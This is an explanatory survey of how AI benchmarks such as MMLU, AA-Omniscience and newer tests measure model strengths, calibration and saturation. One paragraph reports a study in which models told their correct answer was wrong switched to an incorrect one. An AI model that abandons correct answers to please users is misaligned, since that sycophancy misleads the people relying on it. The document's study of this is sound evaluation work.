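| Llama 3.1 70B | Medical Genetics | 93.0% | 97.0% | 57% |
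| Llama 3.1 70B | High School Mathematics | 61.5% | 82.2% | 54% |

The gains in mathematics are far too large to be luck. The gain in Medical Genetics is only four questions out of 100, and anyone looking for the biggest improvement among 57 subjects should expect to find a few that size by chance.

Llama 3.1 8B looks much like GPT-3 when it answers immediately, with elementary mathematics as a weak subject, but it looks good at elementary mathematics when it reasons first. A reader who saw only the results for immediate answers would probably make the mistake of advising against using it for homework help.

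Subject names are a rough guide to where reasoning helps, since many subjects outside mathematics include some calculation. Sprague and colleagues therefore also sorted the questions by whether the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. Those with an equals sign made up only about a tenth of MMLU. For GPT-4o, reasoning added 4.2 points to the overall score, and 2.4 of those points came from these questions. That works out to a gain of about 23 points on these questions and 2 points on the rest.

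"To CoT or not to CoT?" measured how much 14 models gained on MMLU by reasoning before answering. The median share of the gain that came from questions with an equals sign was about 62%. The share was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, 53% for the 8B version and only 10% for Llama 2 7B. Calculation is the largest single source of the gain for most of these models, but several improved on other questions too, so the paper's summary that reasoning makes almost no difference unless an equals sign appears is too simple.

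Moral Scenarios is another subject where reasoning helps. In a review of 110 earlier papers, Sprague and colleagues found that it was among the few tasks outside mathematics and logic with a large reported gain. They attribute the gain to the task's structure, since answering two separate questions and combining the results takes some logic. Albrecht and colleagues, however, saw no improvement in preliminary tests that prompted GPT-3 to reason about single moral scenarios, and the model often invented facts in its explanations. Both results are better explained by a problem with the format than by a lack of moral knowledge.

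Reasoning matters more on tests with more calculation. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), which introduced a harder successor to MMLU, reports that reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points on MMLU and 19.1 on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4 Turbo gained 15.3 points on MMLU-Pro and lost 0.2 on MMLU. The paper presents this as a sign that MMLU-Pro requires deeper reasoning, but the larger amount of calculation is a simpler explanation for much of the difference. In tests by Sprague and colleagues, over 40% of GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro questions and replies contained an equals sign, about four times the share on MMLU.

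Written reasoning can also lower a score. In the tests, it raised the average over 25 tasks by 23 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 25 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, but both models got worse at recommending films and at spotting humorous misspellings of names. An evaluator who uses it for every subject may therefore lower a few scores while raising others.

### What instruction tuning adds

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many different tasks, each written as an instruction with a good reply. Unlike a new prompt, it changes the model's weights and may add knowledge, so a higher score afterwards is weaker evidence about what the original model could do.

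Instruction tuning seems to have only a small effect on recent models' MMLU scores. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) found modest improvements on MMLU, whether the instructions were clean or deliberately altered, and more consistent improvements on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The paper suggests that pretraining already covers the kind of material in MMLU, which leaves little for instruction tuning to add.

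GPT-3's ten-point gain from fine-tuning looks large by comparison. Perhaps a model from 2020 had more to learn about the format, whereas newer models' pretraining data includes many multiple-choice questions. If fine-tuning mostly taught GPT-3 the format, its scores should have risen most in subjects with awkward questions, such as Moral Scenarios, and least in those where it lacked the facts. Testing this would require the scores for each subject before and after fine-tuning, because averages hide these differences.

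### What a few-shot score bounds

A few-shot score is a model's accuracy under one procedure. Apart from sampling error and contamination, the model can do at least that well under the best procedure, and it may do better. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 46.8% in Elementary Mathematics was measured correctly, but the same weights could reach 88.4% under a different procedure.

A high score is therefore stronger evidence of knowledge than a low score is of its absence. GPT-3's 69% in US Foreign Policy is good evidence that it had learned a fair amount about the subject, since it could not easily have scored that high otherwise, whereas its 26% in Moral Scenarios is poor evidence that it had learned nothing about right and wrong. Each further testing procedure that fails to raise a low score makes a real gap in knowledge more likely, but repeated failures cannot prove that the gap exists.

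How far to search for the best test procedure depends on the purpose of the test. A company that plans to use a model with a fixed prompt and one-word replies should test it that way, and 46.8% is the relevant figure for that company. A safety evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone do harm needs to search for the best procedure, because a determined user will too.

If an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions and reports the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. The evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another, but MMLU's validation sets are too small for this in most subjects.

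## Comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy

GPT-3 got 69% of the questions right in US Foreign Policy and 26% in College Chemistry. If it were also less confident about chemistry, a user who hadn't seen these scores could avoid many of the chemistry mistakes by checking or discarding its low-confidence answers. An evaluator who finds a weak subject therefore also needs to know whether the model's confidence is lower there, because users get no warning if it isn't.

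Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody should trust a model's predictions unless the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence is a good estimate of its chance of being right. When a calibrated model has 80% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are correct.

### Reading confidence from the letter probabilities

Letter scoring also gives the model's confidence in its answer, without running the model again. In the invented example about counting the numbers from 25 to 100, the model gave A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.36, 0.41, 0.08 and 0.07 after five solved examples. These add up to 0.92. The model's confidence in its answer, B, is B's share of that total, which is 0.41/0.92, or about 45%.

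Without solved examples, the four letters had a total probability of only 0.50, because "76" was the most probable token. The model's confidence in B was therefore 0.24/0.50, or 48%. This was slightly higher than with solved examples, even though the model was much less likely to produce a letter, which is one reason to be wary of zero-shot confidence.

A model's confidence is the largest of the probabilities it gives the four answers, so it is always at least 25%. If the model is only guessing in a subject, its accuracy is about 25%, and any preference for a particular letter makes it overconfident by raising its confidence above that.

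### Two measures of calibration

The simplest measure for a subject is the gap between the model's average confidence and its accuracy. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as in this invented subject with 100 questions:

| Answers | Number | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 50 | 90% | 60% | +30 points |
| Low confidence | 50 | 30% | 60% | −30 points |
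| **All** | **100** | **60%** | **60%** | **0** |

The gap is zero, yet the confidence is useless, because the model is right equally often whether its confidence is high or low. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error catches this. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and computes

√(Σ (*n*ᵢ/*n*)(*c*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²),

where bin *i* has *n*ᵢ of the *n* answers, an average confidence of *c*ᵢ and an accuracy of *a*ᵢ. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.3, or 30%.

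Many later studies use the expected calibration error, which averages the sizes of the differences between confidence and accuracy without squaring them. It is also 30% in this example. If confidence differed from accuracy by 40 points for half the answers and matched it for the rest, the expected calibration error would be 20% and the RMS error 28%, because squaring gives large differences more weight.

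### GPT-3's results

Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy in each of the 57 subjects.

| | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in any subject | 24 points | 14 points |
| Correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects | 0.63 | 0.81 |

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" describes the zero-shot relationship between GPT-3's confidence and its accuracy as weak, which seems a little harsh for a correlation of 0.63. When the prompt included solved examples, GPT-3's average confidence would have been a fairly good guide to which subjects it was bad at. But a correlation doesn't detect a constant error. A model that was 20 points overconfident in every subject would still have a correlation of 1.

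Luck also contributes to the largest gaps. In a subject with 100 questions, accuracy has a standard error of almost 5 points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would probably have a gap of about 10 points in at least one of the 57 subjects. The few-shot maximum of 14 points is not far above that, but the zero-shot maximum of 24 is much too large to be luck.

GPT-3's zero-shot RMS calibration error in Elementary Mathematics was 19.4%. This measure is never negative, so chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model a positive error. With the subject's 378 questions in ten equal bins, that error would be about 7%. Most of the 19.4% therefore reflects real miscalibration. GPT-3's accuracy in this subject was also close to that of random guessing.

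When asked "How many chromosomes do all human somatic cells contain?", GPT-3 answered 23 with 97.5% confidence, even with solved examples. The correct answer is 46. (Somatic cells are all the body's cells except eggs and sperm and the cells that produce them.) GPT-3 would have been right if the question had asked for pairs of chromosomes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a small change to the question would also have made many of its other confident errors correct. Such errors show that users can't treat 97.5% confidence as certainty, but single cases don't establish poor calibration, since a calibrated model is wrong on one in every 40 answers at this confidence.

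### Calibration before and after later training

Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found better calibration in Anthropic's models, which had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on MMLU when the prompt included the lettered options. On BIG-Bench, calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples.

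Accuracy and calibration still depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced option D with "none of the above", both got much worse because the model chose that option too rarely. A model can evidently be good at comparing four given answers but unable to tell when all the specific ones are wrong.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows that further training can damage calibration. After pretraining, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a subset of MMLU. The match was much weaker after post-training, the later stage that makes a model follow instructions and behave as its developer wants.

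*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that good calibration is a by-product of pretraining, which rewards a model for giving each possible continuation its true probability. Some later training methods reward preferred replies instead, which encourages a model to put nearly all its probability on one answer. The paper compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and one fine-tuned on example replies were better calibrated than the third, which was also trained on people's preferences between replies.

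Raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities, may partly reverse the damage. Kadavath and colleagues used this method to largely correct the confidence of models trained on human feedback. At temperature *T*, each probability *p* becomes *p*^(1/*T*), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At their temperature of 2.5, a model that had given one option 97% and the other three 1% each would give its first choice 68%. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the options doesn't change. A single temperature worked for three different tests, but it can't fix a model that is overconfident in physics and underconfident in history.

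### Asking the model for a number

Token probabilities are often unavailable for newer models and hard to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Evaluators therefore often ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Stated confidence is a different measurement from token probability, and it tends to be very high. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the median model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 93% of a sample of MMLU questions.

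*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Their average stated confidence was 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from the American law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people.

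To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the correct age. For the narrowest range, one year either way, the average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%.

This pattern makes it hard to identify a model's weak subjects from its confidence. Confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does, so the model is most overconfident on the hardest questions. Reasoning models were much better calibrated on the age questions, with an average calibration error of 3.7%, compared with 15.0% for ordinary chat models.

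A model can be extremely overconfident about problems at the limit of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, and gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving each. Of these, 92 were still open, so if its forecasts were accurate, it would be expected to solve about 46 or more. It solved 11 in about three weeks. This is a remarkable mathematical result, but far short of the forecasts, although more time might have narrowed the difference.

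Newer or more accurate models aren't always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

### Where confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A model can be perfectly calibrated in a subject without helping users decide which answers to discard. If it is right 40% of the time and always states 40% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but every answer looks equally reliable. The model's confidence helps users choose only if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

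In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) measured how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones for 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six domains. The measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model whose confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right scores 50%.

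| Domain | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 75.0% |
| Factual recall | 70.3% |
| Social and moral | 69.7% |
| Humanities | 68.8% |
| Natural science | 66.2% |
| Formal reasoning | 65.5% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the applied domain was significantly ahead of every other domain except factual recall, and no other differences were significant. Difficulty doesn't explain its lead, since models were least accurate in that domain. Cacioli suggests that a model may have a clearer internal signal of whether it has learned a fact than of whether a chain of plausible steps has gone wrong, but does not test this.

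Models differ widely in ways the averages don't show, but a single model's profile is too uncertain to use. When Cacioli split the questions randomly in half, each model's two profiles had a median correlation of only 0.16. Strong models make few mistakes on MMLU, with a median of just 20 wrong answers per model and domain.

Errors in reading the replies can also distort a confidence profile. In the first version of the study, the program inserted a confidence of 50 into 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 records because it could not find a number in the reply. The model's AUROC was 53% with those records, barely better than chance, and 80% without them.

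AUROC can also improve either because a new model corrects its predecessor's high-confidence mistakes or because it is less confident in the answers it still gets wrong. Only the second change makes the model's confidence a better warning of mistakes. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 27B had got wrong with high confidence, but it was nearly as confident as Gemma 3 on those it still got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's high-confidence mistakes, but its average confidence on the rest fell from 89 to 81.

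Calibration also varies by field. For models fine-tuned on social-science research, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports expected calibration errors from 4.3% in psychology to 18.9% in management. Even in the harder fields, the models' most confident answers were usually much more accurate than the rest.

### Letting the model decline to answer

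MMLU does not penalize wrong answers, so a model gains nothing by abstaining. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) also gave no credit for abstaining. The models it tested, from six companies, never declined to answer, and they stated a confidence of 80 or more on 72% of their wrong answers.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in six domains, and its prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* as the numbers of each, the two main measures are:

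- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect replies among those that weren't fully correct. Because it leaves out fully correct replies, a model that answers most questions correctly can have a high rate and still make few mistakes.

If a model has a probability *q* of being right, answering changes its expected net score by *q* − (1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above 50%. If a wrong answer were nine times as bad as a right one is good, as it might be in medicine, the model should answer only when *q* is above 90%. The prompt doesn't include the penalty for a wrong answer, so the test partly measures how cautious a model is by default.

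In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, revised faulty questions and added new ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The table combines results from Jackson and colleagues with newer results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some values are calculated from the published ones and are approximate.

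| Model | Version | Correct | Incorrect | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |

In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a better net score than GPT-5 despite getting less than half as many questions right, because it declined to answer far more often. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score of all 36 models, and only two others scored above zero. Newer models do much better on a harder set of questions, but they still differ in how often they guess. Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gets about four times as many wrong.

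No model led in every domain in 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, in software engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but 16th overall. Jackson and colleagues conclude that users who need reliable facts should choose a model by domain.

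That advice is sensible when the differences are large. Each domain has about 1,000 questions on average, so a net score near zero has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and a narrow lead could be luck. A model can also lead in a domain because it knows more or because it guesses less, and the net score doesn't show which. GPT-5 wrote the questions, which may have favoured OpenAI's models. Many of the sources are from English-speaking countries, so a lead in law may not hold elsewhere.

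The domain chart for the 2026 version colours each score relative to other models' scores in the same domain. The colours therefore show which models are most reliable in law, but not whether a particular model is less reliable in law than in health.

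## Measuring the strengths and weaknesses of current models

Artificial Analysis replaced the easiest AA-Omniscience questions within a year of publishing them. MMLU's test questions have not changed since 2020, and leading models now answer more than 90% of them correctly, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). A useful profile of a current model therefore requires harder questions and often different categories.

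### From 43.9% to the estimated expert level

The table lists some of the highest MMLU scores of their time. Hendrycks and colleagues reported GPT-3's score, and the developers of the other models reported the rest.

| Date | Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| December 2021 | Gopher | 60.0% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.6% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% |
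| September 2024 | OpenAI o1 | 92.3% |

Gemini Ultra passed the estimated expert score of 89.8% a little over three years after MMLU came out. Both Gemini Ultra and o1 wrote out their reasoning before answering, so part of their lead over GPT-4 comes from this procedure. OpenAI reported that o1 beat its predecessor, GPT-4o, in 54 of the 57 subjects.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the test, partly because specialised subjects might not have enough training text. Chinchilla soon beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and more text, so more training text was still available. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, but its technical report says the model did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. Most of GPT-4's ability on such exams must therefore have come from pretraining, and the doubt looks too pessimistic.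 It is harder to say whether scale alone would have been enough to exceed the estimated expert score, because the first models to do so also used written reasoning.

Forecasters also underestimated the progress. In 2021, MMLU co-author Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions from professional forecasters, who expected a best score of 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed the 2023 figure 15 months early, and GPT-4 later exceeded that figure by 23 points. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) about the best score by mid-2025. The experts gave the actual outcome a probability of 25%, and the superforecasters gave it 7%.

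### What is left to get wrong on MMLU

o1 scored 92.3%, so it lost 7.7 points. By the earlier estimate from MMLU-Redux, a perfect model would lose about 2.6 points because some questions have a wrong answer key, no correct option, or several correct options. So roughly a third of the points o1 lost may have been impossible for any model to earn. The share could be larger, because later work found wrong answer keys that the MMLU-Redux experts had missed.

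The faulty questions are concentrated in a few subjects, such as Virology, and strong models now tend to score lowest in these subjects. By the earlier formula for wrong answer keys, a model with a true accuracy of 95% in every subject would score 64% in Virology, 75% in College Chemistry and 93% in Professional Law.

MMLU questions can also be used to measure sycophancy rather than knowledge. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 questions that every model in their study answered correctly. They told the model its answer was wrong and counted how often it switched to an incorrect one. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, switched 12% of the time after fine-tuning on example replies, and 32% after further training on preferences between replies.

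### When a benchmark stops separating models

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated. One example of a stagnated benchmark is LiveBench, a regularly updated test. Its top models all score around 79%, so they are hard to tell apart even though they still miss about a fifth of the questions.

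Akhtar and colleagues compute a saturation index from the best score *s*₁, the fifth-best score *s*₅ and the number of questions *n*:

SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/√*n*)

index = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE)²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, which include MMLU and MMLU-Pro, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation. Fourteen of these had an index of at least 0.9.

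These counts depend heavily on the divisor used in the standard error, so "nearly half" is a rough figure. The usual formula divides by *n*, but the index divides by √*n* so that very large tests don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 93% on MMLU and the fifth-best 92%. With √*n*, the index is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. With *n*, the one-point gap is more than three standard errors and the index is almost zero. Using √*n* is partly justified because MMLU's questions aren't independent. But when Akhtar and colleagues switched from √*n* to *n*, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed at the same one of five saturation levels, though their order changed little.

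They also tested several common ideas about what keeps a benchmark useful for longer:

| Property | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Newer test | 43% saturated if under two years old, 55% if over five | The trend isn't statistically significant |
| More questions | Less saturation | The formula partly guarantees this |
| Private questions | No clear difference | Only four of the 60 tests are private |
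| Free answers instead of multiple choice | No clear difference | |
| Several languages | Less saturation | These tests are 16 months younger on average |
| Questions by experts | Less saturation at a similar age | Test age still complicates the comparison |

The result for answer format is the most useful, because it is based on groups of 31 and 28 benchmarks of similar age. Free answers remove lucky guesses and the need to match an answer to its letter, but the result gives no reason to expect them to make a test last longer. The result for private questions is much weaker, because four tests are too few to show that secrecy has no benefit. Secrecy also still protects against contamination.

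Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger or harder tests, new questions added regularly, published error bars and a rule, set in advance, for when to retire a test. They also point out that saturation is good news, and needs no fix, if the test is valid and models have mastered what it measures.

### Mathematics and physics, from weakness to strength

GPT-3 scored 28% in both High School Physics and College Physics, and 30% in Elementary Mathematics. Six years later, the best models score close to the maximum on the hardest tests in these fields.

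FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for that model on a revised Tier 4. Later that month, the reporter henry (2026) wrote in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra had also solved the last of the problems that no model had solved before.

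*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics calculations from specialists. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Solving this problem took one of the original paper's authors about a day. The models worked as agents, with a program that let them run code and, in one of two conditions, search the web.

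| Model | With web search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra answered 49 problems correctly, at a cost of about $2.30 per problem. Several of these answers seemed wrong at first, but the specialists checked and found that the errors were in their own solutions. The model missed one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either. Because web search had little effect, Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

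A score of 49 out of 50 has a Wilson interval from 89.5% to 99.6%, and each model attempted the set only once per condition. The problems span 11 themes with two to seven problems each, far too few to profile a model's strengths and weaknesses within physics. All of them are well-posed calculations with a checkable answer. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents are much worse at choosing interesting problems, or at switching to an easier one when the first proves too hard.

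These tests differ from MMLU in procedure as well as difficulty. GPT-3 had to answer with one token, while the agents could work on most problems for up to eight hours. Letting models calculate before they answer therefore explains some of the change in the profile, but not all of it, because extra time wouldn't help a model that didn't know the methods.

Differences within physics are harder to establish. On the university-level questions of *Physics* (2025), GPT-6 Astra scored 94.1% in atomic physics and 80.4% in optics. Because optics has only 51 questions, this gap is just 2.3 standard errors. That is below the Bonferroni threshold of about 2.9 for the 15 possible comparisons among six domains, though it would pass an ordinary significance test. GPT-6 Sol, a sister model with a slightly lower overall score, answered three more optics questions correctly than Astra, for a score of 86.3%.

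Leading models still differ by field. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into an overall index and computes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. GPT-6 Astra led overall, 166 to 164, so the overall index would mislead a company looking for a programming model.

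### How newer tests draw their categories

MMLU took its subjects from the titles of existing exams. Later tests have used broader fields, narrower fields or single skills.

| Test | Basis for the categories | Number | Questions in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Existing exams | 57 | 100 to 1,534 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad disciplines | 14 | 381 to 1,351 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate disciplines | 285 | At least 50 |
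| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic subjects | Over 100 | At most 25 on average |
| Humanity's First Exam | Single skills | 20 | About 27 on average |

MMLU-Pro merges MMLU's subjects into 14 disciplines and adds questions from other sources. It also leaves out questions that most of eight models could answer. The larger categories make scores more precise but hide differences between subjects such as Jurisprudence and Professional Law. Models soon scored highly on this test too, and Artificial Analysis now lists it among its legacy evaluations.

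*SuperGPQA* (2025) has 26,529 questions in 285 graduate disciplines and covers fields that MMLU leaves out, including many in engineering and agriculture. But a score near 60% on 50 questions has a standard error of 7 points, so many of the 285 scores are too uncertain to compare. The test also groups its disciplines into 72 fields and 13 broad areas, and the scores for these larger groups are more useful for most purposes.

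In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), including Hendrycks, set out to write a test at the limit of human knowledge. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed its 2,500 questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that the designers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly.

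That filter makes the subject scores hard to interpret. If models were already good at history, the filter would remove most history questions and keep only the most obscure. Models would then score low on history because the remaining questions are hard, even though they know the subject well. Mathematics also makes up 41% of the test, while the other 1,475 or so questions cover about a hundred subjects, or roughly 15 each.

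Questions this difficult are also hard to check. According to the page *Humanity's Last Exam* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The test's designers partly replicated the finding. If the estimate is right, a model that knew every answer would score only about 70% on those questions. Artificial Analysis has moved the full test to its legacy list and now uses 1,000 of its questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, not by subject.

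### Tests of things that people find easy

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected social-media posts about models' elementary mistakes and expanded them into 500 trial questions. Many of these required several skills at once, so the researchers labelled the skills and clustered them into 23 single-skill categories, 20 of which have questions in the final test. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

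The 544 questions are in 136 families of four closely related questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and across the questions in a family. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% on this stricter measure (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

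The stricter count accounts for much of this drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gives four right answers in a row 89% of the time (0.97⁴). But the lower figure is still the relevant one for a user who repeatedly runs the same kind of task without checking the results.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and written reasoning helped much less with it than with text. MMLU has no images, so it could not have measured this weakness. But the 73% depends partly on how the test was built. It would rise if the test included more visual questions, and at least one of five models had to get the original question in each family wrong. Some categories are also tiny. Causal reasoning has two families, so a score for that skill alone would mean very little.

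*HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids the second problem by establishing that people can solve its tasks, regardless of how models perform on them. Its 2,876 questions cover seven categories, from reading text in images to tracking objects, and models still show consistent weaknesses on them. So the visual weakness probably isn't just a product of selecting questions that models get wrong.

But "visual perception" may be too broad a category. GPT-6 Astra did better than people on photographs in *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement. It got 94.2% of questions about relative position right, compared with 87.2% for people, and 85.6% of questions about whether objects are within a certain distance, compared with 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the gaps are only a rough guide. Still, a model that miscounts coffee mugs can apparently judge distances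 well, and a single score for vision would average the two abilities.

### Finding weak categories from the results

All these designers chose their categories before testing. An evaluator can also derive categories from the questions and the model's results, which may reveal a weakness that nobody thought to make a category for.

*EvalTree* (2025), by Zhiyuan Zeng and three colleagues, looks for a model's weaknesses by grouping questions according to the abilities they require. A language model first describes the ability that each question requires. A program converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar descriptions, and uses them to sort the questions into groups and smaller subgroups. A language model then names each group. The groups form a tree, with broad abilities such as algebra near the top and narrower ones below. Finally, the program searches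 the tree for groups in which the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold.

If the tree groups the calculation questions from Elementary Mathematics, College Physics and Professional Accounting together, a model's poor arithmetic appears as one weakness instead of three.

Searching many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% everywhere, and the tree has 200 groups of 20 questions. The model will still score 60% or less in about six of them by chance. The evaluator should therefore use half of the questions to find weak groups and the other half to check them, or write new questions for each suspected weakness. Writing new questions is better when a group is small, and it also tests whether the group's name describes what the model gets wrong.

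A different approach is to rate each question by how much of each ability it demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales, which cover abilities such as attention and logical reasoning as well as knowledge of particular fields. A language model rates each question on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. The ability of a tested model on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

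If a model correctly answers nearly all questions rated 2 for logical reasoning, half of those rated 4 and few of those rated 5, its logical reasoning ability is about 4, whichever subjects the questions come from. This method resembles item response theory, but the difficulty ratings come from written criteria instead of the results of many models. An evaluator can therefore rate a new question before any model has answered it and predict which models will get it right.

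The method depends on the quality of the ratings. A language model may underrate a demand that it meets easily. The demands also often occur together, since questions that need advanced knowledge tend to need more reasoning. An evaluator should compare some ratings with those of human experts and include questions that are high on one scale and low on the others.

### Choosing categories for a new evaluation

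A category is useful only if the models under test can still do better on it. An evaluator can check this easily by running the strongest available model first. If it scores 97%, the remaining mistakes may be worth reading one by one, but the score won't distinguish it from other strong models. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes a test that leaves an extreme amount of room for improvement, consisting of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026.

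The number of questions must suit the gap that matters. For two categories with *n* questions each, accuracy near *p* and a smallest interesting gap of *d*, the required number is about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(2.8/*d*)².

With 2.8 in the formula, a real gap of size *d* has an 80% chance of being statistically significant at the 5% level. For accuracy near 80% and a gap of 10 points, *n* is about 250, so an evaluator with 500 questions is better off dividing them into two categories than into ten. Many MMLU subjects have fewer than 250 questions, as do nearly all the categories in the newer tests other than MMLU-Pro.

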